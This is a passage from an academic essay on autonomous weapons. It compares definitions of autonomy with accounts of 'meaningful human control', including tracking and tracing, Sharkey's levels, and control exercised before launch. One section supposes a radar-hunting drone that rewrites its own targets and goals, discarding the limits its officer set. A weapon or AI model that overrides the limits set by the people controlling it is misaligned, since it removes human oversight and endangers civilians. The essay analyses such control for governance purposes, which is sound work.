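Crootof (2015) thinks that lawyers should resist measuring autonomy along several axes. She mainly objects to three engineering measures: how often a robot must be in contact with its operator, how well it copes with uncertainty, and how "assertive" it is (how able it is to change its plan to complete its mission). A weapon may score differently on each measure at each of four stages of a decision (observing, orienting, deciding and acting), so it would need twelve scores. Crootof calls this "a confusing and unnecessary level of particularity" for a treaty. She also fears that technical definitions could separate weapons that behave alike in practice. She mentions Scharre and Horowitz's dimensions only in a footnote, but the objection would apply to them too.

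Crootof instead asks only whether a human must take some affirmative action before the weapon can use lethal force against a specific target. If so, the weapon is at most semi-autonomous. If not, it is autonomous, though autonomous weapons may still differ in capability.

She may well be right when it comes to defining a class of weapons in a treaty, since negotiators who can't agree on one definition are unlikely to agree on twelve scores. But her test is much better suited to classifying weapons than to deciding who is responsible for a death. The officer with twenty seconds takes an affirmative action each time she clicks, as does the drone crew, so the test puts both in one category even though their responsibility differs greatly.

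Crootof also assesses control separately from a weapon's official category. She criticises the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons because it can cover both an operator who identifies the target and one who merely fails to veto an attack that the weapon has prepared. She writes that the second operator has only nominal control, a judgement she could not make from the category alone. When she considers who might be responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions, she lists the operator, the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer, the weapon itself, or some combination. Knowing that the weapon is autonomous does not help to determine which of them is responsible.

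### The objection that autonomy erodes control

A harder objection is that, although autonomy and control are different things, more autonomy usually means less human control. The longer a weapon runs without human input, the more its surroundings can change after the last human decision. A veto is useless if the weapon acts faster than people can react. Operating without a data link is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy, but a weapon without a link cannot receive a veto at all. Two autonomous systems may also interact in ways that neither side's programmers foresaw, as trading algorithms did in the American stock market crash of May 2010, when prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes. Since responsibility depends partly on prediction and control, a high level of autonomy would then be good evidence that the people involved were less responsible.

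Much of this is true, and the grid doesn't refute it. Its four hand-picked cases show that autonomy doesn't always predict human control, but not how often it fails to. But a correlation supports using autonomy only as a rough guide to control. In a hypothetical set of 100 accidental killings, highly autonomous weapons caused 50, and human control was poor in 40 of those. Less autonomous weapons caused the other 50, and control was poor in 15. Despite this strong correlation, an inquiry that inferred control from autonomy alone would be wrong about 10 cases in the first group and 15 in the second, or a quarter of the total. Even a far stronger correlation would be a poor reason to skip the investigation when someone's guilt depends on it.

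The correlation also depends on how armed forces behave. Because autonomous weapons are hard to predict, careful commanders confine them to places and targets where less can go wrong, as most navies have done with their defensive guns. These limits weaken the correlation, and it will get stronger if armed forces drop them, as the ICRC fears. Schraagen argues that humans can control military systems because the systems' autonomy has bounds, and two weapons at the same autonomy level can have very different bounds.

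Some control that appears lost has moved to other people. Scharre observes that autonomous weapons shift control over specific engagements from the soldier on the battlefield to the engineers, testers and evaluators who program the target specifications. A scale that measures only the soldier's control would record this shift as a loss. It may be one, since an engineer who writes a specification three years before a war knows very little about the street where the weapon will be used. But we would have to examine the engineer's work to find out.

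The objection is hard to use as an excuse. If autonomy tends to make it harder to predict what a weapon will do and to intervene after launch, and commanders know this, then a commander who chooses a more autonomous weapon has more reason to take care before launch. She should study the area more closely, set narrower limits, or choose another weapon.

### A weapon that revises its own mission

Autonomy and control do seem to be linked at the extreme. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, an article from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), cites a British military definition under which an autonomous weapon understands higher-level intent and chooses a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control". Under this definition, high autonomy with high control is close to a contradiction, so that corner of the grid is empty regardless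 of how real weapons work.

Wording alone can't show that high autonomy rules out high human responsibility, because the functional definition of autonomy allows a weapon to have both, and Phalanx does. But the two can conflict in other weapons. Suppose an army sends out a drone to destroy radars, and the drone can rewrite its own target profile, search area and goals. After a day it calculates that attacking power stations would do more to win the war. The officer's limits no longer restrict the drone, since it can discard them. In this case, the drone's capabilities do imply that nobody has much control over it.

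Waser (2013) draws a useful distinction between operational autonomy, which a tool can have, and volitional autonomy, which requires an entity with its own intent or goals. He complains that both the Pentagon's directive and the campaign against killer robots had overlooked it. A munition that changes its route to avoid a storm has operational autonomy, however sophisticated its route planning. A drone that replaces its goal might have volitional autonomy. Hellström (2012), in *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, similarly uses "autonomous power" to identify which robots a discussion of responsibility should cover.

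Proponents of separate assessment must concede that if a weapon can revise every limit set for it, its level of autonomy does show that people can't control what it does next, though not who is responsible. Somebody built a weapon that could discard its orders, and somebody released it. That second person may have read a warning, or the manufacturer may have concealed one. As with the minefield, these facts affect who is to blame, but the weapon's level of autonomy is the same in either case. Whether the weapon itself could deserve blame depends on whether it governs itself in the moral sense.

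DIIS considers a gradual change more realistic than a sudden leap to such machines. It expects "creeping autonomy", in which the line between human and machine action blurs as armies combine artificial intelligence with surveillance and target acquisition. This would make both human control and the level of autonomy harder to assess, so it is not a reason to assess the level instead of control.

### Triggering scrutiny and settling responsibility

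Regulators may object that this is too subtle to write into a rule. A ministry deciding which weapons need extra testing can't investigate what each future officer will know, so it needs a criterion that people can apply in advance. Prestes (2025), in *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, warns that misclassifying a system leads to missed opportunities or preventable risks, and that vague definitions in ordinary language make such mistakes common. Such a criterion is difficult to define in any case because, as the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* points out, autonomy is a functionality that many kinds of equipment might have, not a device that inspectors can pick out.

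A bright line based on autonomy is compatible with separate assessment if it is used only to decide which weapons need a closer look. Travellers who carry more than a set sum of cash across a border often have to declare it. That rule is useful even though not everyone above the limit is a money launderer and not everyone below it is honest. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons works in a similar way. It defines a category of autonomous weapons and, in the version that Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes, requires a waiver to develop or deploy some of them. Weapons in the category get more scrutiny before anyone uses them, but their classification doesn't determine whom a court should convict afterwards.

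A correlation between autonomy and poor control is a good enough basis for reviewing a weapon but not for a court's verdict, because a mistaken verdict does more harm. If a threshold wrongly selects a harmless weapon for review, the result is some delay and paperwork. If a court treats "autonomous" as proof that no human was at fault, a reckless commander goes free. If it treats "human in the loop" as proof of guilt, an operator may go to prison for a decision she never had a chance to make properly.

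Regulators could also base the rule on human control itself. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues for a legally binding duty to retain meaningful human control over the use of force. It concedes that states will find this difficult, partly because it requires new diplomatic language and partly because autonomy is militarily valuable. Such a duty is closer to what matters than an autonomy level is, but it is harder to check. An inspector can more easily see whether a console has an "approve" button than whether the operator has time to think.

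If regulators set a review threshold based on autonomy alone, manufacturers also have an incentive to stay just below it. They could avoid review by keeping a human click in the process and calling the weapon semi-autonomous. Regulators would then review the ship's gun but not the software that gives an officer twenty seconds for each building. They could close part of this gap by also reviewing any system that recommends targets faster than its operators can check them.

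## What makes human control meaningful

A rule based on human control has to define how much control is enough. The crew of a Phalanx gun, an officer with twenty seconds to approve a strike and an officer who launches a loitering munition all have some influence over what their weapons hit. Campaigners and diplomats call sufficient control "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what it requires.

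### The first lists of conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British government policy. The group had already called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots, and now asked for something broader, a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. The British government's position was that its weapons would always remain under human control, and the word "meaningful" let campaigners ask what that control amounted to. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

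Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, summarise the three conditions in the 2013 paper:

- **Information.** The people who plan and carry out an attack know enough about the target area, the mission's aims, the likely effects, and the grounds for suggesting a particular object as a target.
- **Action.** A human takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

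The officer who has twenty seconds to decide takes a positive action each time she clicks "accept", and her superiors may well hold her accountable for it. But she sees only an address and a confidence score, so she lacks the information that meaningful control requires.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, expanded the list in a briefing for diplomats at the United Nations talks in Geneva. They start from two premises. One is that people broadly reject the idea of a machine applying force without any human control. The other is that someone who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. From these they derive four elements:

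- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can find out what it is doing and why.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A human starts the process while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Each element is a matter of degree and depends on work done at different times. Designers, buyers and trainers build control in before a war, commanders exercise it during an attack, and courts and armed forces hold people to account afterwards. If designers neglect to make a weapon predictable, a commander can't make up for that during an attack.

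The element of timely intervention is broad. Roff and Moyes say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system might intervene. A circuit that shut down the munition when it left the search area would apparently count. That is a sensible safeguard, but it is human control only in the sense that somebody decided beforehand when the circuit should act.

They are much stricter about which decisions a human must make. International humanitarian law places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that a human must make a legal judgement for each attack. On this reading, approving a campaign does not count as controlling the attacks within it, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to another without a human order.

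Suppose a large drone carries ten missiles and spends a day searching a province for radars. If the army describes the whole day as one attack, an officer makes a single judgement in the morning about ten places she knows little about, and by evening her information is many hours old. Roff and Moyes want a requirement of human control partly to stop armies from stretching the word "attack" in this way. But they admit that nobody has settled how far apart the targets of one attack may be, or how long it may last. Article 36 had already accepted that one attack can include several objects, so counting missiles doesn't determine where one attack ends and another begins.

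### Current practice as the standard

Horowitz and Scharre look for a standard of meaningful human control in how soldiers already use weapons. They describe a person in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, the person fires it but has no meaningful control over it. They compare this person with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. But the pilot knows what the missile does, what the target is likely to be and why the mission is under way, and can judge whether to fire.

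After comparing such cases on land, at sea and in the air, they conclude that meaningful human control has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

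| | Article 36 (2013) | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must know | Enough about the target area, aims and effects | The aim, the technology and the context | Enough to ensure the action is lawful |
| What a human must do | Take a positive step to start the attack | Act while the information is relevant | Make an informed, conscious decision |
| Stopping the weapon | Not on the list | Timely intervention, perhaps by another system | Not required after launch |
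| Design of the weapon | Not on the list | Predictable, reliable, transparent | Designed and tested for effective control |
| Accountability | A condition of control | A condition of control | A result of control |

The last row shows a real difference over whether accountability is a condition of control. If it is, a law that makes commanders answerable gives them more control over their weapons, which seems odd when the weapons behave exactly as before. Horowitz and Scharre avoid this problem by treating accountability as a result of people making informed decisions. Roff and Moyes could reply that the law does affect what happens, because commanders who expect to face consequences take more care.

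Horowitz and Scharre developed their version of meaningful human control partly in opposition to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of military robots. In 2014, ICRAC proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Because soldiers have almost never met ICRAC's standard, it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

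This is a good objection to demanding full awareness, but a weaker one to demanding a way to stop the attack. A rock lands within seconds, close to where the thrower aimed it, so little can change on the way. A munition that searches for two hours leaves time for farm workers, buses and ambulances to arrive. People may have tolerated weapons they couldn't stop once released partly because those weapons struck quickly. If so, past practice supports an abort link for weapons that search for a long time.

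Using current practice as a baseline also assumes that current practice is good enough. Roff and Moyes list whether it is among the questions negotiators still have to settle, because commanders' control over existing weapons is already limited. If armies begin to treat twenty-second approvals as normal, a standard based on what armies do might allow them. Horowitz and Scharre's requirement of an informed decision should prevent that, but only if someone uses it to judge the practice it was derived from.

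Meaningful human control may be a way of complying with the existing laws of war, or it may be an additional legal principle. If it is only a means of compliance, a hypothetical weapon that distinguished soldiers from civilians perfectly would need no further human control. Those who want a separate principle worry about who would answer for a malfunction, whether humans ought to make life-and-death judgements themselves, and how many wrong targets a faulty weapon might hit before anyone noticed.

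### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that such lists are hard to assess without a theory of control. They look for one in compatibilism, the view in the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes outside them. On this view, responsibility doesn't depend on a special human power that is lost whenever a machine takes over part of a decision.

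One account of meaningful human control starts from the theory of guidance control that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions. The first is that the process responds to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of situations a strong reason to act differently would have led the person to do so. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that they ought to go out and help a person in the street, yet stay indoors because their decision process does not respond to a reason they fully accept.

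The process also has to be the person's own. They must understand that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has chosen to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but doesn't meet this condition, because the reasons are someone else's.

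Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of one person's mind, whereas a weapon involves programmers, commanders and operators as well as a machine. Each of the original conditions therefore needs a new version.

**Tracking** replaces responsiveness to reasons. The name comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a system that looks for children at a target, this gives two tests:

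- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

A system that has given the right answer every time so far can still fail. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracking requires accurate perception, but the weapon's behaviour must also change when the relevant human moral reasons change. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic control theory in engineering, which emphasises the causal link between a controller and a machine. A joystick gives its user a strong causal link, but that is of little use if the user can't tell what the machine is aiming at. The relevant reasons can also come from people other than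 the operator. If lawmakers required a munition to spare hospitals, it could still be under meaningful human control when it turned away from one that an officer wanted to destroy.

**Tracing** replaces the requirement that the process be one's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Tracing usually means following blame back to a person's own earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to a chain of people, and they want it in place before anything goes wrong, so that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

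### Both conditions applied to the munition

Suppose the officer who launches the radar-hunting munition wants to destroy only air-defence radars. If a military radar transmits, the munition attacks it, as she wants. But it also attacks a weather station that transmits a similar signal, which she has no reason to attack. If farm workers walk up to a radar truck, her reason to attack weakens, but the munition still attacks. Like the wolf classifier, it fails tracking because it responds to a feature that usually accompanies the thing that matters.

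The verdict might change over a stretch of sea containing only warships, because almost every matching signal there would come from a military target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, since they accept that changing the surroundings can improve tracking. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a separate lane. Some allowance of this kind is necessary because an artillery shell can't respond to reasons after it is fired.

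The munition passes tracing if the officer knows that it recognises only emissions, knows what else transmits in the area and accepts that she will have to answer for the strike, because one person then has both the technical understanding and the sense of being answerable. But suppose the programmers know the munition's limits and assume that commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The officer accepts that those decisions are hers, but poor training has led her to think the munition can recognise a radar truck by sight. Nobody then has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well and the programmers understood the machine.

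A regulation that makes commanders responsible would not close the responsibility gap by itself, because a general might sign a form accepting responsibility for factors they are unable to assess. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the operators are trained.

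The case against autonomous weapons in general rests mainly on tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that the robots of their time could not follow the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that the law requires, or adapt to everything that matters morally on a battlefield. For example, a weapon must tell civilians from combatants and also recognise civilians who appear to have joined the fighting. The two conclude that a robot that could start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. This conclusion depends partly on the technology of 2018, so better perception could overturn it. They accept that future weapons with high autonomy might meet both conditions if armies restricted them to suitable operations.

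A harder problem is whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the weapon passes both conditions, since it does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. By that standard, an officer who doesn't care about weather stations would have meaningful control over the radar-hunting munition, while a conscientious officer with the same munition in the same place would not. They could avoid this by saying that the law's reasons count, whatever the officer wants. But then the deliberately unlawful attack should fail the tracking condition too.

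The first reading makes some sense as a way to tell whether a killing reflects a person's will, since a murderer can have excellent control. It would be useless for deciding which weapons to permit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, so their account needs a separate rule against using controllable weapons badly.

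### Different control for different missions

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that any single formula suits every weapon. They start from three common objections to autonomous weapons and give the human a role that answers each one.

To answer the objection that machines will break the laws of war, a human must act as a fail-safe who prevents unlawful attacks. To answer the objection that nobody will be accountable, a human must play a large enough part in the attack for a court to hold them responsible fairly. To answer the objection that machines violate human dignity, a moral agent, not an artificial one, must make decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. A person can fill one of these roles without filling another. For example, an official who signs for every strike in advance may be easy to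 hold accountable but can't act as a fail-safe once the weapon is in the air.

To describe how much control a human has, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels from Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them |
| L3 | A program picks the targets but can't attack until a human agrees |
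| L4 | A program picks and attacks targets while a human watches and can abort |
| L5 | A program picks and attacks targets by itself, following goals that people set beforehand |

The levels run from L1, where humans have the most control over selecting and attacking targets, to L5, full autonomy. Because they rank control rather than the machine's sophistication, Phalanx would be at L3 in manual mode and L4 in automatic mode. Like the older scales, they leave out the conditions under which people decide. They therefore rate the officer with twenty seconds as having one level more human control than the crew of the tightly confined gun, even though the crew has more control over what its weapon hits.

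Amoroso and Tamburrini partly correct for this with "if-then" rules that make the required level depend on the mission, the environment and the weapon. For example, if a weapon only defends a site against incoming objects and operates in a well-structured setting, then a human must supervise and be able to override it. L1 or L2 applies by default, and states would have to agree internationally on each exception.

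They suggest several exceptions. L3 may be enough for a target that planners have chosen in advance, because the human only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. L4 may be enough for systems that protect occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. They move the requirement back towards L1 and L2 for weapons that loiter, learn from data or operate in swarms, because these features make a weapon harder to predict. They rule out L5, although they later allowed for cases where the limits on space and time are so tight that a human still reliably chooses the target.

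The officer's munition loiters and selects its own target, so it is at L5 and would not be allowed. She could use it lawfully only if it sent back an image and let her choose what to hit. This requirement is demanding, but armed forces have made similar changes themselves. An early version of the British Brimstone missile searched for targets on its own within an area an operator had marked out. It did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a human pick the target with a laser.

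The default may still give too much weight to the formal division of work. An officer at L2 who has twenty seconds to choose among five unfamiliar buildings is hardly better placed to judge the target than one at L3 who has a single building to approve. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize this problem and add requirements for the quality of human involvement. The system must give operators information they can understand, including the reasons for a proposed target, and training must teach them where the system is likely to fail. These requirements may improve human control more than choosing a level that gives the operator a larger formal role.

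### Joining planning to design

Umbrello (2021) argues that accounts of control tend to consider either how armed forces plan operations or how engineers design weapons, but that control depends on both. His account therefore has an operational tier and a design tier.

He bases the operational tier on Merel Ekelhof's description of a conventional air strike. A pilot flies to a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Planners have already chosen the compound, had lawyers and military experts vet it, estimated the civilian harm and recommended which bombs to use. The pilot can't see the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and satellite guidance then steers them to the target. The pilot alone has little meaningful control, but the organisation as a whole has a good deal.

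The design tier consists of tracking and tracing. Umbrello's main contribution is to explain what each tier needs from the other. Planners can't responsibly choose a weapon without knowing how it behaves, and designers can't make it respond to the right reasons without knowing the planners' aims and rules. He therefore wants planners to join the design teams. He thinks that if both tiers meet strict conditions, full autonomy is not a problem in itself and more autonomy could even increase human control.

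The air strike example supports Umbrello's argument less than he needs it to. The pilot contributes little because other people have already chosen and studied a specific compound. When a munition finds its own target, nobody has studied that target, so the planning lacks the step that made up for the pilot's ignorance. Umbrello concedes something similar about ground robots in changing situations, where he says planning may not be enough and design has to supply more of the control.

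Spreading control across an organisation also makes tracing harder. Fifty people may each understand one part of an operation while no one both understands how the weapon will behave and knows that they will answer for it. An organisation can be in control in the sense that its plans largely determine the result, but still fail the tracing condition that Umbrello adopts for his design tier.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

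Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about whether the radar-hunting munition may fly without a data link. ICRAC's 2014 standards would forbid it, because nobody could suspend the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also forbid it in nearly all cases. Horowitz and Scharre would permit it if the officer knew enough about the weapon and the area. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the answer would depend on what else was in the area and what the people involved understood.

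Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that "meaningful human control", if left undefined, could become an "empty platitude" that seems to settle the matter but only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. In 2018, China complained more mildly to other states that the concept was "rather general" and needed clarifying. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

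Roff and Moyes reply that critics have misunderstood the purpose of the word "meaningful", which is to mark a standard that negotiators still have to define. Where they set that standard will be a political choice. On this view, a precise definition in 2013 would have been a mistake, because states that disliked it could have left the talks. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that talking about control let diplomats avoid the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. By 2018 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had accepted that humans should stay involved to some extent, although they did not all adopt the phrase "meaningful human control".

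That record supports the reply, at least when it comes to starting a negotiation. The phrase also has some meaning, since nearly everyone who uses it agrees that the person with the light bulb lacks meaningful control. But agreement on such an easy case does little to restrain a government. Diplomats have more recently used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves just as much to whoever judges the context.

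A state may have to give up little to accept the principle of meaningful human control. In 2015 Article 36 told British members of parliament that its principle appeared to be in line with British policy, yet British officials maintained that no new international law was necessary. A treaty that required "meaningful human control" without specifying, for instance, how long a weapon may search for targets or whether someone must be able to call it off would let each government decide whether its own weapons comply.

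## Whether control can be exercised before launch

Many campaigners hold that a weapon nobody can call off is not under meaningful human control. But Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026; published online November 2025) that people can control an off-the-loop weapon through the limits they set before launching it. If he is right, the officer could meaningfully control her radar-hunting munition even without a data link.

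Wood agrees that people should use only weapons they meaningfully control, but he objects to versions of this requirement that he calls "bans in disguise". If a human must directly control every individual attack, no off-the-loop weapon can meet the requirement, and neither can many missile defences that hardly anyone wants to ban. Even a simple weapon that scatters several warheads might be ruled out, because the person firing it can't foresee the conditions each warhead will encounter.

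Wood's argument rests on the assumption that the states and companies involved act in good faith and try to follow the law. He sees no point in discussing rules for people who would ignore all of them. He also assumes that the weapon doesn't learn during use, because if it did, its user could lose control of the rules it follows.

Assuming good faith is fair when asking whether control before launch is possible at all. The assumption is less useful to a government drafting rules, because many people who break rules mean to obey them but are hurried or badly informed.

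### Limits on the weapon, the place and the target

The most basic limits are physical. Wood points out that a weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and that one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Engineers can also program a weapon to switch itself off an hour after launch, which works unless something malfunctions.

The user then chooses where and when the weapon will operate, which affects what it is likely to encounter but not its capabilities. The user also sets the target parameters, such as which sensors must register a match, how close the match has to be, and which markings rule out an attack.

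Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. These sensors can reliably tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The user therefore has to rule out encounters with these vehicles before launch. She can keep the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks may still be out but farmers almost certainly aren't.

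She also has to consider the ground. Requiring all three sensors to agree makes a mistake less likely, but tanks on soft soil cause little vibration, so the weapon might never find one. Wood says she could sensibly switch off the vibration sensor there. If she expected tanks and bulldozers in the same area, she might add a camera instead, but would then have to consider fog and smoke. Wood (2024) argues in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that critics who call such weapons unreliable are wrong to assess the machine alone.

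The example is persuasive, but it depends on the user knowing exactly what the sensors get wrong and on farmers' working hours happening to compensate for it. These conditions may not hold for other weapons or places.

A confidence threshold, another of Wood's suggestions, is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) describes a ground robot whose software is 95% confident that it has found an enemy truck. That figure measures only how well the sensor data fit the software's model. It may be sound in normal light and familiar surroundings, but it could be just as high for cardboard wheels that the enemy has put out as a decoy.

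### The policy loop and the firing loop

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop and the firing loop, from *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* in The Conversation. In the policy loop, somebody or something makes the rules about whom, where and how to attack. In the firing loop, the weapon applies those rules to select and engage targets. The terms "in", "on" and "off the loop" usually describe only the firing loop.

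Welsh's examples distinguish the policy loop, in which targeting rules are set, from the firing loop, in which they are applied. Humans are in both loops of the Patriot anti-missile system, because programmers enter the rules it uses to select targets and someone must press a button before it fires. With a naval mine, humans are in the policy loop but off the firing loop. If a machine devised and applied its own targeting rules, humans would be in neither loop.

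Wood thinks the policy loop is what matters for meaningful human control, but Welsh wants humans in both loops wherever the pace of fighting permits, with exceptions for anti-tank and naval mines. He also wants a complete ban on taking humans out of the policy loop.

Some of the rules are set long before an attack. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that human control is greatest when politicians and researchers first decide what to build, and smallest when the weapon is in use. It recommends tracing responsibility across the weapon's whole life. That is good advice for an inquiry, but early decisions can't replace the limits that users set for a specific attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, insists on this point.

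### The thermostat and the stray bullet

Wood must also address the tracking condition, under which a weapon's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons. He compares a weapon with the thermostat in his office, which he sets to 72°F. If a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and may fall ill in a room that is too cold, Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason.

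In a more elaborate version, the thermostat senses how warm Wood feels and cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater. Wood says he still controls the thermostat, even if he can adjust it only early in the morning. If he forgets about his colleague, he has failed in a duty but still has control.

This counts against a strict reading of tracking, on which every device must itself respond to moral reasons. It is a weaker objection to the version that lets people adapt the surroundings instead. On that version, a user who keeps the anti-tank weapon away from bulldozers improves its tracking, so Wood and his opponents would recommend many of the same precautions. Wood's elaborate thermostat may also use machine learning to get better at sensing how warm he feels, which looks like the learning during use that he rules out for weapons.

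Wood's other case is someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter doesn't control where each bullet lands, but Wood says the shooter clearly has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with gross negligence. If we denied this, he argues, we would also have to say that wind destroys control whenever it pushes a bullet off course.

Control over where bullets land is a matter of degree. A rifleman who aims at a point has far more of it than someone who fires into the air without choosing one, even though wind moves the rifleman's bullet some distance from that point.

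The case also fits badly with Wood's own requirement that users be able to "reasonably foresee the outcomes" of using a weapon. Someone firing blindly can foresee little except that the bullets will come down. If that much foresight is enough, soldiers who lay an unmarked minefield also have meaningful control over it, since they know that somebody may step on a mine.

The case for control before launch is stronger as an argument about blame, because a shooter is at fault for any death the bullet causes, even though nobody could have called it back. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases some human is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows. This claim is easier to accept for the decision than for its consequences, which may include results that no careful person could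 have foreseen.

### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to reliably carry out their own purposes with it. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do so. According to Wood, each attack on an armoured vehicle there results from what the soldier willed.

A system is "will-offloading" if people let it take over their judgement. Wood's typical example is software that recommends targets. The officer who has twenty seconds to approve each building is in the loop but may still have offloaded her will, while the soldier with the off-the-loop weapon has not. Wood thinks the order of events matters, because the soldier has to consider targets and bystanders before launch, whereas the officer starts thinking only after the software proposes a target.

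Wood describes this distinction as a first look, and it depends more on how people use a system than on its type. He accepts that good design and training can help users of recommendation software judge better, but the software can also make their judgement worse. Suppose the soldier attacks D-14 because a program proposed it, and leaves the target parameters at the factory settings. She has offloaded her judgement before the launch, and the weapon extends a will that is hardly hers.

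### The case for keeping a supervisor

Boulanin and colleagues sort the means of control into three categories:

- **The weapon's parameters of use.** Users limit its targets, area, running time and effects, and fit fail-safes.
- **The environment.** Users choose places without civilians, or keep civilians out with fences and warnings.
- **Human–machine interaction.** Someone supervises the weapon and can intervene.

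Wood's method relies on the first two but not the third. Boulanin and colleagues accept that this can sometimes be enough. If a weapon attacks only warships or incoming missiles, its user may reasonably assume at activation that whatever matches the profile will be a lawful target throughout. The user cannot reasonably assume the same of a bridge, which is a lawful target only while its use or location helps the enemy. They conclude that supervision seems necessary in "all but the most static and predictable" settings.

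Landmines are a discouraging example of control over the environment. Nobody can supervise a mine, so armies relied on signs, landmarks and fences. These did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. The precedent counts less against a weapon that reliably switches itself off after an hour, because a mine can outlast the fence around it.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position to Wood, who would exclude self-learning weapons but might permit a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. The paper argues for prohibiting weapons with humans out of the loop, while allowing some with humans on the loop under restrictive conditions. It does not treat the unpredictability of self-learning weapons as necessarily a barrier to using them.

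### Writing the decision down in advance

Devitt wants commanders to think through a weapon's behaviour beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive". The directive is meant for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, weapons that act so slowly that people's attention drifts, and many weapons acting at once. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

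The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations. In these, they would slow down a cyber-defence system enough for people to examine each step, and speed up a long undersea patrol enough to hold their attention.

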